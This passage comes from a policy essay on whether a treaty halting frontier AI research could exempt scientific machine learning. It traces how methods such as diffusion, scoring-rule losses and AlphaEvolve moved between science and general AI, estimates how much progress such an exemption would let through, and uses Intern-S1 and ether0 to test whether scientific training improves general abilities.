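Diffusion models also have scientific origins, but in theoretical physics work that involved no machine learning. A drop of ink in water spreads until the water is evenly coloured. Physicists who study systems away from equilibrium have worked out how the probabilities of such a process running forwards relate to those of its reverse. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues applied this mathematics to a problem in machine learning: models flexible enough to describe data such as photographs usually defined probability distributions that nobody could calculate or draw examples from. The researchers proposed destroying the structure in the data in many small steps, then training a network to undo each one. When the steps are small enough, each reverse step has the same simple mathematical form as the forward step, so the network only has to learn a few quantities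 for each.

In the version that Jonathan Ho and colleagues made popular in 2020, a training program takes an image x₀ and random noise ε, and mixes them:

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε.

If a is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The network predicts the noise, ε, from the mixture and the noise level. Training aims to reduce the loss, a measure of error that here is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this dozens or hundreds of times. By 2022, public image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion worked this way.

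Applying diffusion to text required another change, because a word can't be altered by a small amount the way a number can. One solution is to hide words instead of adding numerical noise. The training program hides a random share of the words in a passage, from a few to nearly all, and the model learns to fill them in. To write, the model starts with a passage in which every word is hidden and fills in several at a time, in whatever order is easiest. LLaDA, published in February 2025 by a group mainly at Renmin University in Beijing, is a model of this kind with eight billion parameters, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its developers reported results comparable to those of Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. By the 6ND estimate, its training used about 10^23 operations. Google and the start-up Inception Labs both announced diffusion language models the same year and promoted them mainly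 for speed, because filling in many words in one pass can be faster than writing them one at a time.

Another approach represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), so that ordinary noise can be added to it. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (November 2026) studies models of this type, called flows, which are closely related to diffusion models and move from noise to data along a smooth path. As of that paper, researchers were still working out which loss function suits these models. Most large language models still generate text one token at a time.

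Machine-learning researchers took the mathematics of diffusion straight from physics and first showed that it worked on images. AlphaFold 3 and GenCast adopted it afterward, so this is not strictly a case of transfer from scientific machine learning to general AI. A science exemption would have made no difference to the early history, because there was no scientific model to exempt, and no proposal would have inspectors read papers on thermodynamics. But later improvements could transfer. If a biologist predicting protein structures finds a way to remove noise in fewer steps, developers of image and language models may want to use it too.

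### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a weather front is equally likely to arrive before or after noon, so the temperature at noon will be either 10 or 20 degrees. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict 15, which will certainly be wrong. The forecaster wants a model that produces 10 in half of its forecasts and 20 in the other half.

A scoring rule gives a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster can't improve the expected score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. The usual choice in weather forecasting is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent samples from the forecast,

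CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E means the average over samples. A lower score is better. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a standard set of tests for weather models, explains the formula as a penalty for error minus a reward for spread. An equivalent definition adds up, over all temperatures, the squared difference between the forecast probability of staying at or below that temperature and what happened (0 or 1).

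In the example of the front, the averages over both outcomes are:

| Forecast | Average error | Half the average gap between samples | CRPS | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 or 20, equally often | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 0 or 30, equally often | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 250 |

The honest forecast scores best on CRPS, while the useless forecast of 15 scores best on squared error. Spread alone doesn't guarantee a good CRPS, since the forecast of 0 or 30 scores worst on both measures.

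Statisticians used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to fit models long before anyone used it to train large networks. *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013) fitted a rainfall model by minimising it. In December 2024, Lang and Alexe reported in *AIFS-CRPS* that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had trained a global machine-learning model on a version of the score, and that the model beat the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times.

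Google's FGN, the 2025 model that beat GenCast, uses the same kind of loss. Each training step runs the network twice on the same weather, with different random noise (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*). For two samples, the loss at each place is their average error minus half the gap between them. The training program averages this over every location, height and variable. The advantage is that a trained model needs only one pass through the network for each forecast step, whereas a diffusion model needs many. FGN has about three times as many parameters as GenCast and produces a forecast for every 6 hours instead of every 12, but it generates a fifteen-day forecast eight times as fast.

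*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) points out a weakness in this loss. CRPS is strictly proper for a single number, but its average over a map is not strictly proper for the map as a whole. Suppose two neighbouring towns either both get rain or both stay dry, with equal probability. A model that decides on rain separately for each town can get the best possible average score, even though half its forecasts show rain in only one town, which never happens. Alet and colleagues reduce this problem through the network's architecture. They feed the same 32 random numbers into every layer and apply them across the whole globe, which pushes the network towards forecasts that vary coherently.

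Language researchers have met a similar problem. An ordinary language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, to write several tokens at once. One network compresses four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers and recovers them with more than 99.9% accuracy. A second network predicts the next vector, so it needs a quarter as many steps. But there are infinitely many possible vectors, so the second network can't list a probability for each. It can only produce samples, as a weather model does.

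Shao and colleagues therefore trained it with the energy score,

S = E‖X − X′‖ − 2 E‖X − y‖,

where the double bars mean the distance between two vectors, and a higher score is better. If the vectors contain only one number, this is exactly −2 times the CRPS. The language model and the weather models thus use the same kind of loss, except that the energy score treats the vector as a whole and so avoids the problem of the two towns. Shao and colleagues also rejected diffusion for the same reason that FGN is faster than GenCast, since running a network dozens of times per vector would waste the time saved by writing four tokens at once. They report quality comparable to strong ordinary language models for considerably less compute. That is promising, but these are a research team's own results, and they do not show what would happen in a model the size of the leading chatbots.

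Tencent and the developers of the weather models seem to have drawn on the same statistics, and the papers do not support the conclusion that Tencent took the idea from the weather models. Shao and colleagues credit two earlier works, *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) and *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025), which used scoring rules to generate text and images. The first appeared seven months before the European Centre's paper and a year before Google's. For the theory, Shao and colleagues cite a 2007 article by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, which Alet and colleagues also cite.

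The one stated link to meteorology is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau published in 1950 as a way to check probability forecasts. Shao and colleagues couldn't use the standard test of language models, which also requires explicit probabilities, so they based a new one on Brier's score. Nobody could reasonably call his article AI research, and a ban could not have kept it from developers of language models.

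Weather forecasting researchers are still combining losses and architectures in new ways. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) treats ordinary CRPS training as a special case of diffusion that starts from pure noise. It also trains the model to remove smaller amounts of noise, but the finished model still makes each forecast step in a single pass. If this improves weather forecasts, the same combination would be obvious to try on vectors that represent text.

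### Using AI to find faster programs

The tools that speed up AI itself began with a question in pure mathematics. The standard way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for better methods by playing a game in which each move added a multiplication and the goal was to finish in as few moves as possible. It found a method that takes 47, but the method works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0, and neural networks don't use that kind of arithmetic.

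Google has since replaced the specialised player with general-purpose models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a system that rewrites computer programs and has improved on AlphaTensor's results. A user supplies a working program and an evaluator, a second program that tests and scores proposed replacements. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), on AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, describes the process as a form of natural selection. The system keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model alters some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the results, and the best go into the next round.

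AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, by finding a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. This made one kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 real or complex matrices with 48 multiplications, but that discovery wasn't the source of the speedup. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used attention kernel by as much as 32.5%, and a new scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

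A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it adds little to algorithmic progress. At the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues use, methods improve by 1% about every three days. The 1% figure is still more informative than the larger figures for individual kernels. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM4LLM* that kernels which look correct and fast in isolated tests can behave differently inside a working language model. All of the AlphaEvolve figures come from Google, which has an interest in them because it sells the tool.

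A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described wider use of the system, though it gave no new figure for Gemini's training. The company now regularly uses it to help design its AI chips. The payments firm Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. The chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to make its models of the forces between atoms, which do the same job as MACE, about four times as fast in both training and use. The same tool thus sped up a scientific model and a payments firm's transformer, with only a different starting program and evaluator for each. In July 2026 Google made it available to any cloud customer. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, and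 that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used the system to write kernels for its Frontier supercomputer. A scientific laboratory would have good reason to do this, and kernels that use a chip efficiently for physics may also do so for training.

Google's closest follow-up so far is a project from November 2026 in which teams of agents based on Gemini 4 looked for quantum algorithms that need fewer resources. The agents had to prove each result in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, before adding it to a shared notebook. They cut the estimated resources needed for one circuit for studying nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8, according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026). Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) names Sergey Shirobokov, who also worked on AlphaEvolve, as the first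 author. None of these results makes AI training cheaper, and today's quantum computers are too small to run the circuits. The way of organising a search among many agents could carry over to AI research, at least for problems where a program can check the answer.

AlphaEvolve is an awkward example of transfer from science to general AI, because it relied heavily on a general-purpose model from the start. Mathematics offered problems with exact answers and no safety concerns on which to demonstrate the method. ControlAI's proposed ban on automated AI research would probably cover Google's use of AlphaEvolve on Gemini. The ban would be much harder to apply to Schrödinger, although both companies ran the same kind of search.

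### An architecture, a loss, software and evidence

People who borrow from scientific machine learning may take an architecture, a loss function, training software, or evidence that an idea works at scale. A ban would affect each of these differently.

An architecture is easy to publish but takes some work to reuse. The equation for Hyena fits on one line, and describing the choice and order of filters takes perhaps another page. But Ku and colleagues advise testing the order of the layers again for each new kind of data, so a language model developer who copied the DNA version would still have to run experiments. Many of these would be small enough to need no approval under the MIRI draft agreement, so only its ban on research would prohibit them.

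A loss function is even easier to transfer. The energy score isn't specific to weather or language, and a programmer can add it to a training program in a few lines. Statisticians have known such scores for decades, so a ban can't suppress them. At most, it can keep a loss off the whitelist for large training runs. Weather models might already fall under that rule. Training each of FGN's four networks took the equivalent of 490 days on a single AI chip, or roughly 10^22 operations at 40% utilisation. Inspectors might have had to approve FGN's loss before Google could train the model, and a language model developer could then have relied on the same approval.

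Training software can also carry advances from science to general AI, but it gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like routine engineering. For StripedHyena 2, the team wrote fast kernels and new ways to split a single long sequence among many chips, and it publicly released its training code, Savanna. This can save another group months of engineering. People also take skills with them when they change jobs. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, contributed to the training software as an independent researcher and had returned to OpenAI by the time the paper appeared. A rule that allowed biologists to publish the DNA model but not its training software would limit this transfer, though it would also make their results harder for other biologists to reproduce.

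Evidence that an idea works at scale is the most expensive of the four to produce. Ku and colleagues observe that remarkably few changes to architecture have brought consistent gains in large language models, so a good result in a small model is a poor guide to how a large one will perform. Evo 2 showed that their own architecture also works in a very large model. A laboratory that builds language models would still have to test it on text, but would know that the architecture and software don't break down at that size. The MIRI draft's ceiling on compute, which Evo 2 exceeds, would by itself prevent most new evidence of this kind. A carveout for a large genome model would allow such evidence to be produced again, even if the model's own output was harmless.

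## How much does science contribute to general AI progress?

Hyena and AlphaEvolve show that transfer happens, but they can't show how often, because they were picked for involving science. A better test is to list the methods used to develop a finished language model and look up where each one came from. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made such a list for two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, made the list to study how much compute it takes to invent a method, but it is useful here too.

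### The methods behind two language models

Barnett covered the two models and the three earlier ones they build on. He found 36 methods for pretraining (a model's main training run) that the developers used or cited as inspiration. For each method, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. The inventors of the transformer, for example, used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10^19 operations. The MIRI draft would start to require approval at 250 times that amount.

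About half of the 36 methods would have been possible on no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, he counted only published experiments, not failures or later tests at larger scale. Among methods that needed substantial compute, the amount also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations by 2028.

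Barnett's table gives each method's category, country and sector, but not its scientific field. Companies produced 29 of the methods and universities seven. Going by the titles of the original papers, none came from scientific machine learning, and only one, warp specialization, came from scientific computing of any kind. DeepSeek used it for V3.

A graphics chip runs its threads in groups called warps, and normally every warp does the same job on different data. Warp specialization gives the warps different jobs. *Optimal Software Pipelining and Warp Specialization for Tensor Core GPUs* (2025) traces the technique through Singe, a 2014 system for simulating combustion. Singe divided the chemistry among the warps so that each had to keep fewer numbers in the chip's fastest memory, which made room for larger reactions. Fast matrix kernels for recent Nvidia chips now routinely use the technique.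 Singe had no model to train, so there would have been no reason for a ban on AI research to cover it. Another tool, CUDA-DMA, also used warp specialization to speed up the movement of data, so the idea wasn't purely a product of chemistry.

The true share could be above zero even though none of the 36 methods came from scientific machine learning. If each method had the same independent chance of coming from that field, a true share of 8% would still produce none in 36 about one time in twenty. The list also omits closed models and everything developers do after pretraining. It credits each method to the paper that introduced it, whatever that paper built on, so a diffusion language model would count as language research even though its mathematics came from physics. It also gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. Counting citations between the two fields would give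 a much larger sample, but researchers cite plenty of work they never use.

### What science borrows

In the scientific models described so far, more ideas came from general AI than went back to it. Attention, diffusion and the convolutions in Evo 2 had all worked on text or images before scientists adopted them. The scientists added a great deal, but general AI often already had the parts that were most useful to it.

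These models were chosen because they are famous, not at random, so they can't give a ratio. If they are typical, an exemption for science would allow little general AI progress. It would also protect science less than it seems to, because a ban on general research would cut off a supply of methods that scientists adapt. A protein laboratory could have far fewer methods to try, even if it were allowed to use any of them. Weather researchers might be affected less, since they took their newest loss function from statistics.

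### How fast methods improve

The cost of a leak depends on how fast methods improve overall. The usual figure of three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It rests on a statistical model of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That works out to

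2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

times a year, which people round up to 3. The 95% interval, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to anything between 1.8 and 6.3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of roughly 2 to 6.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later produced a higher estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as

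C = k ln F + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Llama, since the models in a generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

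This figure is sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives an estimate of 4 times a year, while using the Llama 3.1 models alone gives 20 times. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and kept all three generations in the average.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3× per year, but from the falling price of running open models at a given benchmark score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly developers learn to reach an existing level of capability with less compute. Its figure of 60× depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

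Catching up is easier than moving ahead, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers usually don't count the larger model's training, which makes the small model look extremely efficient. Copying also can't take anyone past the best existing models. The figure of 60 is therefore probably too high as a measure of progress towards superintelligence, but it matters for estimating how many chips a group would need to reproduce an existing dangerous model.

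Epoch AI's post puts the overall rate at about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It attributes much of the gain to better training data, which would tend to reduce science's share. Weather records, for example, don't help a language model write code, though worked proofs might help it reason.

However, scientists tend to publish their work, so science may account for a larger share of the methods that everyone can use than of total progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it studied, while developers' own techniques created differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for a given capability. Outsiders trying to evade a halt would depend on the shared methods.

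### Gains that grow with scale

These estimates generally assume that a method is worth the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without various innovations. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, by training both at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters.

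As compute C increased, the transformer's avoidable error fell in proportion to C^−0.093 and the LSTM's in proportion to C^−0.067. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer therefore grows faster than the transformer's own compute, and the transformer's advantage grows as

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39.

The advantage of early transformers over LSTMs grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. It was 8-fold at the low end of the experiments and 29-fold at a lower error. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to about 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and found a 352-fold gain from the switch. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data (Chinchilla scaling) gave a further 3.7-fold gain, which also depends on scale. The other innovations included in the total together added only a 2.6-fold gain.

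The total gain is about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from two discoveries whose benefits grew each year as companies trained larger models. A fixed cap on training compute would end that growth, so the historical rate probably overstates how fast methods would improve during a halt.

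*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively established. That seems too strong, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. When they varied the gap between the two exponents up or down by 25%, holding the curve fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changing exponents, using published results instead of new experiments, and found their effect negligible.

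If scale does matter this much, small experiments might not show how much a scientific method would help general AI. A biologist might find that a new architecture cuts compute by 10% in a model the size of AlphaFold 2. The same architecture might save nothing in a language model a thousand times larger, or it might cut compute by 90%.

### What a small leak would cost

Suppose a ban stops all progress in methods except what comes through exempt science. Let r be the annual rate of improvement before the ban, and let s be the share that survives. Because gains multiply, the share has to be a share of the logarithm (half of a ninefold gain is threefold). After t years, the leak has reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of

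r^(s × t).

If r is 3 and s is a tenth, r^s is 3^0.1, or a factor of about 1.12 a year, which compounds to a factor of 3 in ten years. If r is 6, the factor is about 1.20 a year and 6 in ten years. Whatever r is, ten years at a tenth of the usual rate produces as much progress as one year without a ban.

The last column of the table applies this to the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. It shows how long the leak would take to make one H100 as capable as sixteen were at the start.

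| Rate before the ban | Estimate from | Leak per year | After 10 years | After 30 years | Years until one H100 does the work of sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.08 | 2.1 | 9 | 37 |
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.12 | 3 | 27 | 25 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.20 | 6 | 216 | 15 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.26 | 10 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 60 | MIRI | 1.51 | 60 | 216,000 | 7 |

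At the lower rates, a leak of this size looks tolerable for a halt of ten years. At the historical rate of threefold a year, one H100 would match sixteen after 25 years with the leak, compared with two and a half years if research were unrestricted. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and after thirty years of the leak, one H100 would match 27 even at the historical rate.

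The leak would also affect scientists, because the technical body would have to lower its thresholds to keep up with it. After ten years at the rate of 3, the threshold for approval would fall from 10^22 to about 3.3 × 10^21 operations, and GraphCast and Aurora would then need approval. After thirty years at the rate of 6, it would fall to about 5 × 10^19, below the training compute of every scientific model in the earlier table. A generous exemption for scientific methods could therefore eventually prevent scientists from training even small models without approval.

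All of this depends most on the assumption that contributions add up independently, so that science's tenth is worth the same whether or not the other nine-tenths continues. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from different methods aren't independent. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested predicts that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but they measured only 7.9 times. They suggest that removing one part from a modern design does extra damage because the other parts no longer fit. If methods depend on each other, science's contribution would shrink once a ban stopped the work it would have combined with. For example, a new way to handle long sequences might be worth little without an optimiser that suits it.

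Methods can also substitute for one another. If a company and a biology laboratory would each have found a way to remove the same inefficiency, banning the company's research only delays the discovery until the laboratory makes it. The leak would then be more than a tenth. The experiments support the first possibility, but only for tiny models and a few changes.

The one-tenth figure is an assumption. Barnett's list suggests that science's past share was smaller, at least by number of methods. But the list covers a time when nobody had a legal reason to prefer science, and a ban would push money and skilled people towards whatever remained legal. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that an agreement would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is roughly right, science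 that contributed a tenth of past progress could matter as much as all the illegal research combined.

The formula also assumes steady progress, whereas real progress seems to come in jumps. A share of a tenth could mean a small, steady contribution each year, or a one-in-ten chance that the next idea as important as the transformer comes from an exempt laboratory. These have the same average but very different risks. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the switch to transformers was worth as much as 53 years of the steady contribution at the historical rate of 3.

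## How could general AI work be presented as science?

Under a ban that exempted science, a company that wanted to go on improving language models could hire chemists, a chemistry institute could hire people who used to build chatbots, and both could describe their work truthfully. The argument that this would undo the ban goes like this:

1. The ban exempts scientific work.
2. Some scientific projects need a model that can reason, write code or plan.
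3. Making a model better at these things for science also makes it better at them elsewhere.
4. The exemption therefore permits what the ban forbids.

All three premises hold for some projects and fail for others. The claim that skills carry over matters most, and developers have published enough test scores to check it roughly.

### What the MIRI draft exempts

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a scientific purpose alone doesn't exempt research from restrictions. Article VIII leaves research on specific applications unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The article's next paragraph is stricter, permitting and encouraging such research only if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities at all. A project that made a language model slightly better at reasoning would arguably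 be exempt under the first wording but not the second.

Under either wording, the exemption no longer applies once a model's general ability rises far enough, so on paper the relabelling argument fails at its first premise. In practice, someone has to measure that rise, and a developer seeking the exemption will know far more about the model than the official who grants it.

Article VIII is aimed at new methods, so training another general-purpose model with familiar ones isn't restricted research. Only the compute limits in Article IV restrict that training.

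The carveouts from those limits are looser than the exemption for research, because Article IV doesn't repeat the condition about general cognitive capabilities. A hospital consortium could ask for a carveout for a very large language model on the ground that doctors would use it, and the draft doesn't require anyone to check what else the model could do, though a careful Director-General would. The carveouts seem to be the weakest point in the draft's treatment of science, because they depend on a model's purpose, which doesn't limit what the model can do.

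### Which science needs general abilities?

Many scientific models, such as GraphCast and AlphaFold 2, don't need general abilities. But someone who wants a program to read a thousand papers, choose the next experiment and analyse the results needs it to reason, code and plan, and will keep wanting it to get better at all three.

Research agents are the clearest case. A research agent is a program that lets a language model take many steps by itself, such as searching for papers or running code, and use the result of each step to choose the next. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built one called Robin in 2025. Robin read the literature on a common cause of blindness, proposed experiments, analysed the data after human scientists ran them, and suggested an existing glaucoma drug as a treatment. It ran on general-purpose language models. Searching papers and analysing data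 are not specific to eye research, so a better Robin would probably also be a better assistant for an AI researcher.

Several larger projects openly combine general AI with science, and they have good scientific reasons to seek general ability. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers launched in 2025, wants to build AI scientists and connect them to automated laboratories, starting with materials. Lila Sciences, a Massachusetts company with a similar plan, calls its goal "scientific superintelligence", a phrase that would be awkward to defend under a law against superintelligence. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to train large scientific models and build AI agents on federal research data.

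It is less clear whether a general model does specialised science better. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, compares the laboratory's trillion-parameter language model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying dataset. Across 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins, the large model averaged 52.5 points and the specialised model 39.2. The large model won 17 of the tasks, though it did much worse at sorting non-coding RNA into families (34.5 against 63.1). The laboratory concludes that a large enough general model can outperform a specialised model on the tasks the specialised model was built for.

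That may be right, but the laboratory's model was also larger and used data the laboratory had reworked. The result therefore doesn't show that skill at conversation or code helped with proteins. A model of the same size trained only on biology might have done just as well.

### Intern-S1

Intern-S1, the predecessor of that model, is a good test of what scientific training does to a general model, because its developers published scores for the model they started from. *Intern-S1* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes how they added components for reading images and measurements such as seismic signals to Qwen3-235B, an open general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They then trained it on another five trillion tokens of text. They openly present the result as both a research tool and a step towards artificial general intelligence.

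More than half of the added text, over 2.5 trillion tokens, was scientific. That figure is less certain than it looks, because mathematics counted as one of the six scientific fields and much of the text came from web pages that a filter had sorted by field. Hand checks of samples found that filtering raised the share of text belonging to the intended field from about 2% to a little over 50%. A rule that set a minimum scientific share would have to specify who classifies the text.

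Under the MIRI draft, nobody would have got as far as asking about the share, because the added training was well over the 10^23 ceiling on post-training. Intern-S1 uses 28 billion parameters at a time, so the estimate from earlier gives

6 × (2.8 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23.

About six billion of those parameters belong to the component that reads images, which isn't used when the model trains on text. Without them the total is 6.6 × 10^23, still more than six times the ceiling. The draft would have allowed training on about 760 billion tokens, less than a third of the scientific text alone, so Shanghai AI Laboratory would have needed a carveout. The compute limit is the main restriction on projects of this size, and calling the project science would matter only if it helped to win that carveout.

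The table compares each finished model with the model it came from. Intern-S1-mini is a smaller version of Intern-S1 that Bai and colleagues built on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen3-235B | Intern-S1 | Qwen3-8B | Intern-S1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from 14 fields | 82.2 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 71.1 | 77.3 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
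| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 81.5 | 86.0 | 67.3 | 80.0 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 85.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| SmolInstruct | Tasks with small molecules | 28.7 | 51.0 | 17.6 | 32.2 |
| ChemBench | Chemistry knowledge and reasoning | 75.8 | 83.4 | 61.1 | 76.5 |
| MatBench | Properties of materials | 52.1 | 75.0 | 45.2 | 61.6 |
| ProteinLMBench | Questions about proteins | 59.8 | 63.1 | 59.1 | 63.1 |

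Bai and colleagues class the first four tests as general and the last four as scientific. The large model gained an average of 3.4 points on the general tests and 14.0 on the scientific ones, and the small model gained 3.3 and 12.6. For both models, the general gain was about a quarter of the scientific gain.

That quarter doesn't measure the spillover from science, because nearly half the added text wasn't scientific. Bai and colleagues then also used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. There were more than a thousand kinds of task, including ciphers, board games, mathematics and ordinary conversation, and much of the general gain presumably came from this training. GPQA is also a science test, even if it's listed under another heading. AIME has only 30 problems, so the large model's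 gain there amounts to one or two more correct answers. The small model got worse at following instructions.

To isolate the effect of scientific text, a researcher would have to train two copies of one model with equal compute, one on scientific text and the other on more of its earlier training data, and then compare them on an unrelated task such as programming. These scores can't replace that experiment, but they suggest that any spillover from science is modest.

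The training methods used for Intern-S1 are a separate problem. Bai and colleagues say that their reinforcement learning reached leading results in a tenth of the training time of recent work. Intern-S1 is a general-purpose model, so the methods would suit others of that kind. Article VIII restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop general-purpose systems towards superintelligence. A tenfold saving in one stage of training might qualify, in which case a regulator could approve the model but would still have to suppress part of the paper.

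### A chemistry model that forgot how to chat

Scientific training can also destroy general skills. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, which FutureHouse built from Mistral-Small, a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters. ether0 reasons in English and answers with a molecule or a reaction. A user might ask how to change a molecule so that it dissolves more easily, or how to make it from chemicals a laboratory can buy.

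FutureHouse trained ether0 on 640,730 chemistry problems with reinforcement learning. For each problem the model writes several answers, and a program gives answer i a reward r_i, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then uses the quantity

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If one of four answers is right, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the right one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, they score the same and the model learns almost nothing.

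FutureHouse first trained seven specialist models on groups of related tasks, then trained a single model on their correct answers. A final round of reinforcement learning trained that model on all the tasks, using 384 H100 chips for four days. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed only about 1.3 × 10^23 operations in that round, and at 40% utilisation about 5 × 10^22. Under the MIRI draft, FutureHouse would have needed approval for the final round but probably not a carveout. The science exemption matters most for projects of this size, because the compute ceiling doesn't determine whether they are allowed.

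There is decent evidence that starting from a general model helped. ether0 reached 70% accuracy at predicting the product of a reaction after training on 46,000 examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised model that isn't a large language model, reached 64% after nearly 480,000. When ether0's team retrained it on their own set of about 60,000 examples, it never passed 30%. A version of ether0 trained to answer without reasoning in words did worse on most tasks, but reasoning brought no clear benefit for adjusting solubility or completing a partial molecule.

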